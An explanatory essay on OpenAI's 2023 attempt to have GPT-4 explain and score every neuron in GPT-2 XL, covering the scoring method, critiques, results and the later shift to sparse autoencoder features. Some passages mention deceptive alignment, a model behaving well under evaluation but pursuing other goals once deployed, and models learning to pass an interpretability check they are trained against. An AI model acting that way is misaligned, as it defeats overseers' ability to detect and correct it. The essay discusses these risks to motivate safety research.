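# The 2023 forecast that language models would automatically explain every neuron

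## What was predicted in 2023, and why

Automated interpretability uses AI models to describe the internal parts of a neural network and to test the descriptions. The best-known early attempt came from OpenAI in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write and score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, called it the largest such effort up to then. Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI expected the explanations to improve as AI improved, and hoped eventually to interpret its largest models and find safety problems in them.

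### Neurons and how people read them

GPT-2 and GPT-4 are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step until the network can predict the next token. Every layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, and the hidden units of the MLP are the neurons. A neuron multiplies the token's vector x by a set of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

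a = f(w · x + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation on that token, and the neuron "fires" when a is far from zero. The layer then adds a · v to the token's vector, where v is a second set of learned weights. So w determines when the neuron fires, and v determines how that affects later layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, for a total of 307,200 neurons.

Training does not label a model's neurons with meanings. To work out what a neuron represents, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. With image models, they can also work out which picture would activate the neuron most. Fortune (2021) described an OpenAI study of this kind on a model that handles both pictures and words. One neuron responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man and to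 the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

Researchers can see what makes a neuron fire by looking at passages. To learn what the firing does, they use ablation, which means replacing the activation with zero or its average and checking how the model's output changes.

Inspecting neurons by hand is slow. At ten minutes per neuron, which is only a guess, one person working full time would need about 25 years to inspect GPT-2 XL. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), has about 4.7 million neurons, which would take close to 400 years. OpenAI said it automated the job because manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

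### Why a neuron may have no short description

Explaining every neuron would be much easier if each one stood for one concept. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with a well-known statement of that ideal by Elhage and colleagues, in which one neuron of an image classifier fires only for red and another only for a dog's snout. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

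The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over an overlapping set of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes it as fitting n features into d dimensions, where d is smaller than n, which causes interference between the features. The smallest case has two neurons and three concepts. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the network can place three directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of these have a dot product of cos 120° = −1/2, so when two concepts appear together, they interfere, and each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 1/2. Rare concepts seldom appear together, so the network can gain more from the extra concept than it loses to interference. Each neuron takes part in at least two of the concepts no matter how the three directions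 are rotated, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

If superposition is common, many neurons have no accurate short explanation for even a more intelligent explainer to find. In the toy models that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* summarises, the most frequent and important features got neurons of their own, and superposition increased for rarer ones. Whether full-size language models follow the same pattern was an open question in 2023. One response is to look for better units than neurons, as researchers later did with sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a model's activations in terms of a large learned dictionary).

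### What OpenAI hoped for

OpenAI placed the project under the "third pillar" of its approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This pillar was automating alignment research. OpenAI liked that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", because it expected future models to be more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, and so to produce better explanations. There was some evidence for this, since average scores rose with the capability of the model writing the explanations, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

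William Saunders and Jeff Wu, who led the project, explained its purpose in a TechCrunch interview that Mobiinside reprinted. Saunders wanted ways to anticipate problems with an AI system and to know whether to trust its answers. Wu hoped for good explanations of what single neurons respond to, how neurons affect one another, and the model's circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out some behaviour.

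The hardest target was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation but would pursue different goals once in use. Tests of behaviour may not catch such a model, which is the main argument for examining its internals. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the paper's warning that the AI assistant used for this might not be trustworthy either. The researchers hoped that smaller, trustworthy assistants would either scale to a "full interpretability audit" or teach them enough to build sturdier methods. Using less capable assistants for the sake of trust conflicts with the expectation that more capable explainers would produce better labels.

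Jan Leike, a co-author who was head of alignment at OpenAI, gave the fullest account of the reasoning in two podcast interviews that summer. Leike told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a useful method has to work in fine detail, to avoid missing anything important, and across the entire network, because what researchers are looking for might be anywhere. People who study a model by hand get the detail but don't cover the whole network. A method that did both would be "a complete game changer". In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike outlined a way to do this. Researchers would work out how to analyse one part in detail, record what they did, and have AI systems repeat it everywhere.

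Automated interpretability was by then part of OpenAI's plan for aligning superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to the whole effort. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, check that it was aligned, and use it to align more capable systems. Automated interpretability would help with the check by searching for "problematic internals". Leike told Wiblin that interpretability tools were more useful for independent checks than for training, because a model trained against such a tool would probably learn to pass, making the tool useless.

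### How much OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI didn't say when its models would explain neurons well, or what percentage of neurons they would explain. Its four-year goal, which runs to mid-2027, was for alignment in general. "Every neuron explained" is therefore a strong interpretation of a hope that OpenAI expressed with caveats. That interpretation has some basis, since OpenAI ran the procedure on every neuron in one model and wanted to interpret its largest models, but the company never said that every neuron would get a good explanation.

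OpenAI also published serious objections to its own method. Some neurons may behave in ways too complex for a short description, or may represent concepts for which people have no words. The explanations described what a neuron responds to in the text, but not its effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on periods could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. Because the explanations described correlations rather than mechanisms, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The procedure also used a lot of computing power, and it worked less well when the models being explained were larger, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI said there was "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal something like dishonesty.

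Leike was more candid in conversation, telling Filan that the explanations "aren't very good" and that neurons were "not quite the right thing to interpret". He said progress would require both a better unit and a way to scale, and thought it reasonable to believe that finding the better unit was much harder. He told Wiblin that OpenAI could in theory run the method on GPT-4, but that it would be very expensive and not yet worth the money. He also considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. Given these remarks, it would be unfair to judge the forecast on neurons alone. A later method that explained some other unit well would support the forecast, though not the strong reading of it.

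### Early reactions

Press coverage mostly included the caveats. The Independent's headline, which began *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself*, also mentioned "major problems". TechCrunch raised the cynical view that the tool was an advertisement for GPT-4, since it needed GPT-4 to work. Wu replied that the choice of GPT-4 was incidental and that the results, if anything, showed its weaknesses.

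The more useful arguments appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In the thread *New OpenAI Paper*, one commenter found it "extremely reassuring" that OpenAI would take on such a project but did not expect much from the approach. The commenter suggested that each part of a network might need its own kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure for GPT-4 to follow. Or a few analyses might reveal everything of interest, and the other several hundred thousand would add nothing.

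Another commenter predicted that GPT-6 would probably be able to analyse all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5, a much bolder forecast than OpenAI's. The score is roughly how well a model can predict the neuron's real activations from the explanation alone, with 1 as a perfect match. Someone replied that superposition might make this impossible for any explainer.

Participants in the thread also debated whether only a larger model can understand a given model. Some argued that a more capable mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, so understanding it takes proportionally more intelligence. Others argued that growth adds more neurons without making each one harder to explain. Suppose every neuron performs one elementary operation on two neurons in the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 then looks very complicated to someone starting from scratch, but it is no harder to understand than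 one in layer 6 for someone who already understands layers 1 to 31. This argument is sound if the explanations of the lower layers are right, but with most scores as low as they were in 2023, errors would accumulate long before layer 32.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay posted that August, criticised the use of the labels more than their quality. It argued against "enumerative safety", the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A unit that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting danger, and researchers could not tell which from the label. Because of superposition, they would also have to check sets of neurons, or directions, and there are far too many of those. The essay also said that researchers had already labelled neurons automatically in vision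 models, with little visible benefit to safety. The point about guns seems the most durable, because it would hold even if every label were accurate.

### Five claims to check

OpenAI's statements contain at least five separate claims, and later evidence can support some while counting against others.

1. AI models can label every unit of a network at a bearable cost. OpenAI had produced a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, good or bad. The open part was cost, and whether anyone would pay it for a model people actually use.

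2. Labels improve as explainers improve. This is the claim OpenAI stated most directly. A fair test keeps the units and the scoring fixed and changes only the explainer. If scores levelled off while most labels were still poor, the limit would lie in the units.

3. The method keeps up as subject models grow. OpenAI did not promise this, but its hope of interpreting its largest models depends on it, and its own results in 2023 pointed the other way.

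4. The method extends from single units to circuits, and then to general hypotheses. OpenAI wanted models to "form, test, and iterate on" hypotheses as a human interpretability researcher would. Labels for isolated units, however accurate, do not meet that description.

5. The method helps to find alignment problems in deployed models. A complete set of labels would not be enough. Leike described to Filan the kind of result he would find really impressive: researchers apply their tools to a reward model (the model that supplies the training signal when developers train a chatbot on human preferences), one as large as GPT-4, and learn something about it that nobody knew before.

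## How GPT-4 explained and scored GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI's procedure involves three models. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes a short explanation of each neuron, and the simulator uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and repeat an unconfirmed estimate of 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, over 1,000 times as many.

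### From text excerpts to a score

OpenAI began by running a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later modified OpenAI's code, the sample consisted of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and GPT-4 received the five excerpts in which the neuron had its highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.)

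The prompt listed each token with its activation beside it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It also included a few worked examples for other neurons. GPT-4 then completed a sentence about what activates the neuron. The Decoder quotes a typical result: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

The simulator receives the explanation, a new excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, and a hint that most activations will be 0, but it has no access to the neuron. For each token, it assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and OpenAI takes the probability-weighted average as the prediction. For example, probabilities of 10% for 0, 70% for 1 and 20% for 2 give a predicted activation of 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. Because "unknown" stays in place throughout, one pass through the simulator yields predictions for the whole excerpt,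 whereas predicting one token at a time would take a separate pass for each.

In the last step, OpenAI compares the predictions with the real activations. The explanation score is their correlation coefficient. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The sums run over the tokens of all the scored excerpts together. A perfect match scores 1, and a score near 0 means the predictions carry almost no information about the neuron. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant doesn't change r, so the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 doesn't have to match the neuron's units.

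Suppose GPT-4 has explained a neuron as "words for metals", and the text is the six tokens "an old copper or silver coin".

| | an | old | copper | or | silver | coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The simulator correctly predicts the firing on "copper", misses the one on "coin" and predicts one on "silver" that didn't happen. The averages are 3 and 3.33. The numerator is 40, and the two sums of squares are 110 and 133.3, so r = 40 / √(110 × 133.3) ≈ 0.33. One false alarm has a large effect in a sample this small, and the score would have been 0.73 if the simulator had correctly predicted 0 for "silver" and still missed "coin".

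The square of the score is the share of the neuron's variance that the predictions explain when they are scaled optimally. A score of 0.8 therefore means that they explain 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.33 means about 11%.

An explanation could in principle score high by working as a code between two copies of GPT-4 while meaning nothing to a person. OpenAI tested for this by asking people to compare explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. OpenAI also scored some explanations by putting the simulated activations into GPT-2 and measuring how its output changed, but this took a lot of compute, and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute.

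### Why the choice of text matters

The same explanation can get very different scores on different text. OpenAI reported two versions of the score. Random-only scoring uses excerpts drawn at random, while top-and-random scoring adds excerpts in which the neuron fires strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* says that top-and-random scoring uses five excerpts of each kind.

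Random text is a hard test partly because most neurons rarely fire. A handful of random excerpts may contain only one or two firings, so the score depends heavily on luck. If the neuron's activation never varies in the sample, the formula divides by zero and the score is undefined.

An explanation that misses one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings can also score well or badly depending on the text. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on legal terms and 5 on weather words, and the explanation mentions only the legal terms. If OpenAI picked 100 tokens partly for strong activations, they might include five legal terms and one weather word, and a simulator that followed the explanation perfectly would score 0.97. In 100 tokens of ordinary text, there might be one legal term and ten weather words, and the same simulator would score 0.53. GPT-4 was likely to write this kind of partial explanation because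 it worked from five excerpts out of 60,000, and a neuron's weaker meanings seldom appear in those five.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI reported top-and-random scores to check whether the method would work if someone solved the problem of polysemantic neurons. But someone auditing a model wants to know what a neuron does on ordinary text. Random-only scores are a better guide to that, and they were lower.

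Neither version is good at catching explanations that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". This explanation is half wrong, but its score drops only if "2001" appears in the scored text. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of finding it among five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

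EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, makes a similar complaint about words in context. A simulator working from a broad explanation could predict that a neuron fires on every "stop", whatever the surrounding words, and still achieve a high correlation. OpenAI already knew about this problem. The author notes of Bills and colleagues credit one of its researchers, Leo Gao, with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were overly broad.

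The correlation formula has held up fairly well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 metrics for such explanations with two sanity checks, and correlation was one of only five that passed both. Most of the weakness comes from which excerpts OpenAI scored and how few it scored.

### What the scores showed

The scores were mostly low, and Atkinson and Feucht describe a decline from the early layers to the late ones, with top-and-random scores more encouraging than the others. In layer 10, still in the first quarter of the network, the average neuron scored 0.147. An explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the neuron's variance.

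Singh, Hsu and colleagues used a different method to test explanations. They asked a language model to write new text that fits an explanation, then measured whether that text raised the activation of the unit being explained. They applied this to BERT, an older language model from Google, and to units that were combinations of neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that their scores also got worse in later layers. The decline is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4's simulations or to GPT-2.

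One likely reason is that early layers respond more to individual words, while later layers respond to context. To help separate the two, OpenAI used a baseline that predicted each neuron's activations on new text from a lookup table of its average activation on every token. The table doesn't account for context, so if a neuron outputs 9 on a third of the appearances of "bank" and 0 on the rest, it predicts 3 every time. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write explanations from the table's top entries, without showing it any full excerpts.

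An explanation that scores no better than the table may capture only which words activate the neuron. If it scores better, the neuron probably depends on context. Bills and colleagues used such comparisons to find many of their less trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes. They also found one that activates when a pattern in the text breaks.

Most of the best-explained neurons weren't of this kind. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were in the early layers. OpenAI called most of its well-explained neurons "not very interesting" and said GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones. Safety work needs explanations of the interesting neurons, since something like dishonesty is unlikely to show up as a response to a single word.

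Contractors also wrote explanations for some of the neurons as a comparison, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. At least some of the shortfall was therefore due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons, and a more capable explainer could fix that part. In an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, Jeff Wu said that many neurons activate on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and that sometimes there is a pattern but GPT-4 cannot find it. OpenAI's published results don't include the number of neurons in each group, and the forecast depends a great deal on those numbers.

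### Three figures for the well-explained neurons

Later writers give different figures for the share of neurons that GPT-4 explained well, usually about 0.3%, 0.6% or 1.7%. All three are compatible.

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's announcement, which reported "over 1,000" neurons with a score of at least 0.8. Dividing 1,000 by 307,200 gives 0.33%, but the true share is somewhat higher because 1,000 is a rounded minimum. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses the same threshold and puts the number at about 1,700, which is 0.55%, or 0.6% rounded.

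The figure of 1.7% fits a lower threshold of about 0.7. Atkinson and Feucht say that a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons, which leaves about 1.5% above it, and slightly more would be above 0.7. In this network, 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, not the 1,700 that scored 0.8 or above. At a score of 0.7, the explanation accounts for about half of the neuron's variance.

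Even by the most generous of these figures, more than 98% of the neurons lack a good explanation. The high scores may also be partly luck. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 use OpenAI's original prompt to re-explain neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, and the new explanations scored only 0.228 on average. Much of the drop may come from their weaker simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, and from the extra steps OpenAI had taken to refine its published explanations. But choosing neurons for their high scores also selects those that did well by chance on a small set of excerpts, so their average score would be expected to fall on a second test.

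### What raised the scores

OpenAI found several ways to improve on these results, and they differ in how much they help the forecast.

OpenAI also had GPT-4 revise its explanations. It asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, ran them through GPT-2 to get the neuron's real activations, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation based on the results. This directly addresses overly broad explanations. For the "don't stop" neuron, a sentence such as "the bus will stop here" would show whether the word "stop" alone is enough to activate it.

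Later researchers extended the idea. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which a version of GPT-4 designs its own experiments on the neurons of image models. For artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into components and looks for the best explanation of each.

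Atkinson and Feucht report that stronger explainers brought only slow gains. Larger simulators also made better predictions, though they still did worse than human simulators. A low score may therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the simulator failed to apply a good one. Better AI would raise some scores even if the explanations stayed the same.

Scores also improved when OpenAI trained subject models with other activation functions (other choices for the curve f). One was a sparse function, which sets more activations to zero, so each neuron would tend to respond to fewer things. But the developer has to make this change before training, so it can't help explain models that already exist.

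The largest gain came from giving up on single neurons. OpenAI searched for directions instead, a direction being a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer:

d = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ₆₄₀₀a₆₄₀₀

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The search starts with random weights and alternates between two steps. First, GPT-4 explains the current direction and simulates its activations from the explanation, as it would for a neuron. Then OpenAI holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the weights so that d correlates better with them. Because the simulation is fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the weights, and calculus shows which change to the weights improves it fastest. GPT-4 then explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

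In layer 10, the directions that OpenAI found this way averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. These scores correspond to about 52% and 2% of variance explained. The explainer and simulator were the same, so the gain came from explaining directions instead of neurons.

The comparison favors the directions, because the search selected them, but not the neurons, for their scores. The directions' average score also doesn't measure how much of the layer they cover or whether GPT-2 uses them. A few hundred well-explained directions might leave most of what the layer does unexplained. Still, GPT-4 could explain these directions quite well in a layer whose neurons it mostly could not explain, which is good evidence that using neurons as the unit of explanation was a large part of the problem.

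### A better prompt

Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had simply received the information in a poor format. In OpenAI's prompt, a number followed every token, so the text took up four times as many tokens as it would by itself and was hard for a person to read. They tried four simpler formats:

- "Summary" showed the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly.
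- "Highlight" put those tokens in square brackets within the text.
- "Highlight Summary" did both.
- The fourth format also did both and added the activation values of the listed tokens.

The researchers then generated explanations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator because OpenAI didn't give outsiders the token probabilities needed to use GPT-4. The scores below are averages for neurons drawn at random from every layer. For the ratings, five of the researchers judged explanations on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. They rated only explanations of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35.

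| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Highlight Summary with values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

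For GPT-3.5, every new prompt beat the original, and Summary did best. Adding the activation values made the results worse, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign that explainers struggle with too much complexity. For GPT-4, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference. With either model, explaining all 307,200 neurons would take about 720 million prompt tokens in the original format and about 295 million with Summary.

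The scores cast doubt on the claim that explanations improve as explainers improve. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.025 with OpenAI's prompt, but the gap disappeared with Summary. On the neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, GPT-3.5 with Summary scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.293 to 0.225. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues drew separate samples of neurons for the two explainers, and a GPT-3.5 simulator may not be able to use the finer points in GPT-4's explanations. The human raters did give GPT-4 slightly higher marks. Still, GPT-4 scored between 0.119 and 0.124 on random neurons whatever the prompt, so the prompt's format was not what kept its scores low. The remaining possible causes are the neurons themselves, the simulator, and the limits of what five excerpts can reveal.

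The ratings are also surprisingly high compared with the simulation scores. Raters gave GPT-4's explanations with the original prompt 4.37 out of 5, but on the same kind of neuron these explanations averaged 0.228 in simulation. The raters judged each explanation against a display of the neuron's activations. It seems that an explanation can convince an expert in that setting and still be a poor guide to when the neuron will fire.

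Lee and colleagues also used OpenAI's "neuron puzzles", 19 artificial activation patterns that its researchers made by hand, each with a known correct explanation. They used a language model to turn each explanation and the correct one into vectors, then measured the cosine of the angle between them. GPT-4's score rose from 0.856 with the original prompt to 0.866 with Summary, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.842 to 0.850. With so few puzzles, these differences are at the edge of statistical significance. But tests like this don't need the simulator, and they can distinguish between a failure to find a good explanation and a neuron that doesn't have one.

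### Larger subject models

The least encouraging trend concerned the size of the subject model. Atkinson and Feucht write that explanation scores "plummet" as it grows.

OpenAI suggested that larger models are harder to explain because their later layers are difficult. If that were the only reason, the early layers of a large model would be about as easy to explain as those of a small one. The difficulty of later layers would still be a serious problem, since they probably contain the more abstract concepts that matter for safety. Neurons throughout larger models may also respond to subtler things, or the simulator may have more trouble applying explanations of them.

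Either way, this trend works against the one OpenAI was relying on. Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable and fell steeply as the subject became larger. OpenAI wanted to interpret its largest models, so the explainer and the subject would grow together, and the explainer could no longer be 1,000 times larger than the subject. If both trends had continued, the average explanation of a neuron in OpenAI's newest model would have become worse over time.

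## Whether labels of dictionary features predict when they fire

Within five months of OpenAI's neuron paper, two groups of researchers had published labels for features instead of neurons. Features are the entries of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a model's activations. A feature can draw on many neurons, each of which can belong to many features. If superposition is the reason most neurons have no short description, feature labels should predict firing better than neuron labels do. They do in nearly every comparison, although the typical feature label is still mediocre.

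### Why researchers changed the unit

OpenAI had a hint of this in its own data, where directions combining a whole layer's neurons scored far above single neurons. But its search used GPT-4 at every step and found one direction at a time. An SAE learns thousands or millions of features together and doesn't need a model like GPT-4 until the labelling starts.

Another option was to train models whose neurons each have a single meaning. Anthropic spent a lot of time on this before giving up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that even in models trained so that only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still had more than one meaning.

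They explain this with a toy model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. This suggests a limit to what OpenAI could have gained from sparser activation functions. SAEs also have the advantage of working on existing models.

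### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes in a vector x of a model's activations and tries to output the same vector. The vector may hold the activations of an MLP layer's neurons. It may also be the residual stream, which is the name for the token's vector that the layers update in turn. Between input and output, the SAE has to express x in terms of its features:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

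x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the activations in x for each feature, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The list f holds the features' activations and is usually much longer than x. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_d) by that feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector to produce the reconstruction x̂.

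Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets more accurate. The other term grows in proportion to the total feature activation, so training pushes the SAE to use few features on each token. The number λ sets the weight of this term. The directions must have a fixed length, or training could shrink the term by making activations tiny and directions long.

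Suppose x is exactly a times the direction of one feature. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, the penalty λf shrinks a strong activation from 10 to 9 and a weak one from 0.5 to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the others to zero.

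An SAE can split a polysemantic neuron into separate features. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. As a simplified example, a layer might have five neurons, with each concept making a different pair of them output 1. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the layer has room for ten concepts, and neuron 1 responds to four of them. For each concept's feature, the SAE's encoder adds the outputs of the concept's two neurons and subtracts 1.

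| Text | Neurons 1 to 5 | Citation feature (neurons 1, 2) | Korean feature (neurons 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citation | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| English dialogue | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| HTTP request | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Korean text | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Neuron 1 outputs 1 on all four texts, so no short label fits it. Each feature fires on only one of the texts. The method depends on concepts rarely appearing together. A citation within Korean text, for example, would give neuron outputs of 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the dialogue feature would fire even though the text contains no dialogue.

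### Features compared with neurons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. They scored 150 features with OpenAI's procedure, using GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They compared these features with random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

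In the early layers, the features scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they only matched independent component analysis, and in the last layer they showed almost no advantage. The residual stream's coordinates were also a weak baseline, since they were no more interpretable than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues also tested MLP layers, where they could compare features with actual neurons, and many features scored higher than the neurons. But in some of those dictionaries, fewer than half of the features fired often enough to be scored.

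The scores varied a lot from label to label. For the first five features in layer 1, they were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Each score came from 640 tokens, half of them chosen because the feature fired strongly.

Bricken and colleagues found a much larger gap, in a much smaller model. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the SAE they studied most had 4,096 features. They left out 460 features that never fired or almost never did. One of the authors then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using a rubric with a maximum of 14 points:

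- up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation of the unit
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well it fits the tokens that the unit makes more likely, with a possible extra point if the ones that don't fit have weaker effects
- up to 3 for how specific it is

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. The rater saw text from the whole range of activation strengths, which makes this a fairer test than OpenAI's mixture of top and random excerpts, but it relied on one person's judgement of 162 units.

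Claude got a similar result when it wrote the labels and used them to predict activations on 540 tokens per unit. It also used the labels to predict which tokens a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

For a few features, chosen because they were easy to test, Bricken and colleagues could replace the language model with a mechanical rule. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fires, and 98% when it fires strongly. So the label "Arabic script" seems to fit, but a rule for detecting that script had a correlation of 0.74 with the feature's activation, which accounts for only 55% of the variance. This is partly because the feature doesn't fire on certain Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires. Similar rules had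 correlations of 0.80 for a DNA feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew one, and 0.38 for one that responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A low correlation therefore doesn't always mean that a label has the wrong topic.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a large model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, wrote labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations from those labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons on average. Most features also did not duplicate a single neuron. For 82% of the features in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier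 layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label fits the text on which a feature fires, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For the four features they examined most closely, strong activations matched the labels well, and weak activations matched them less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to check whether a feature fires whenever text fits its label, because it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias.

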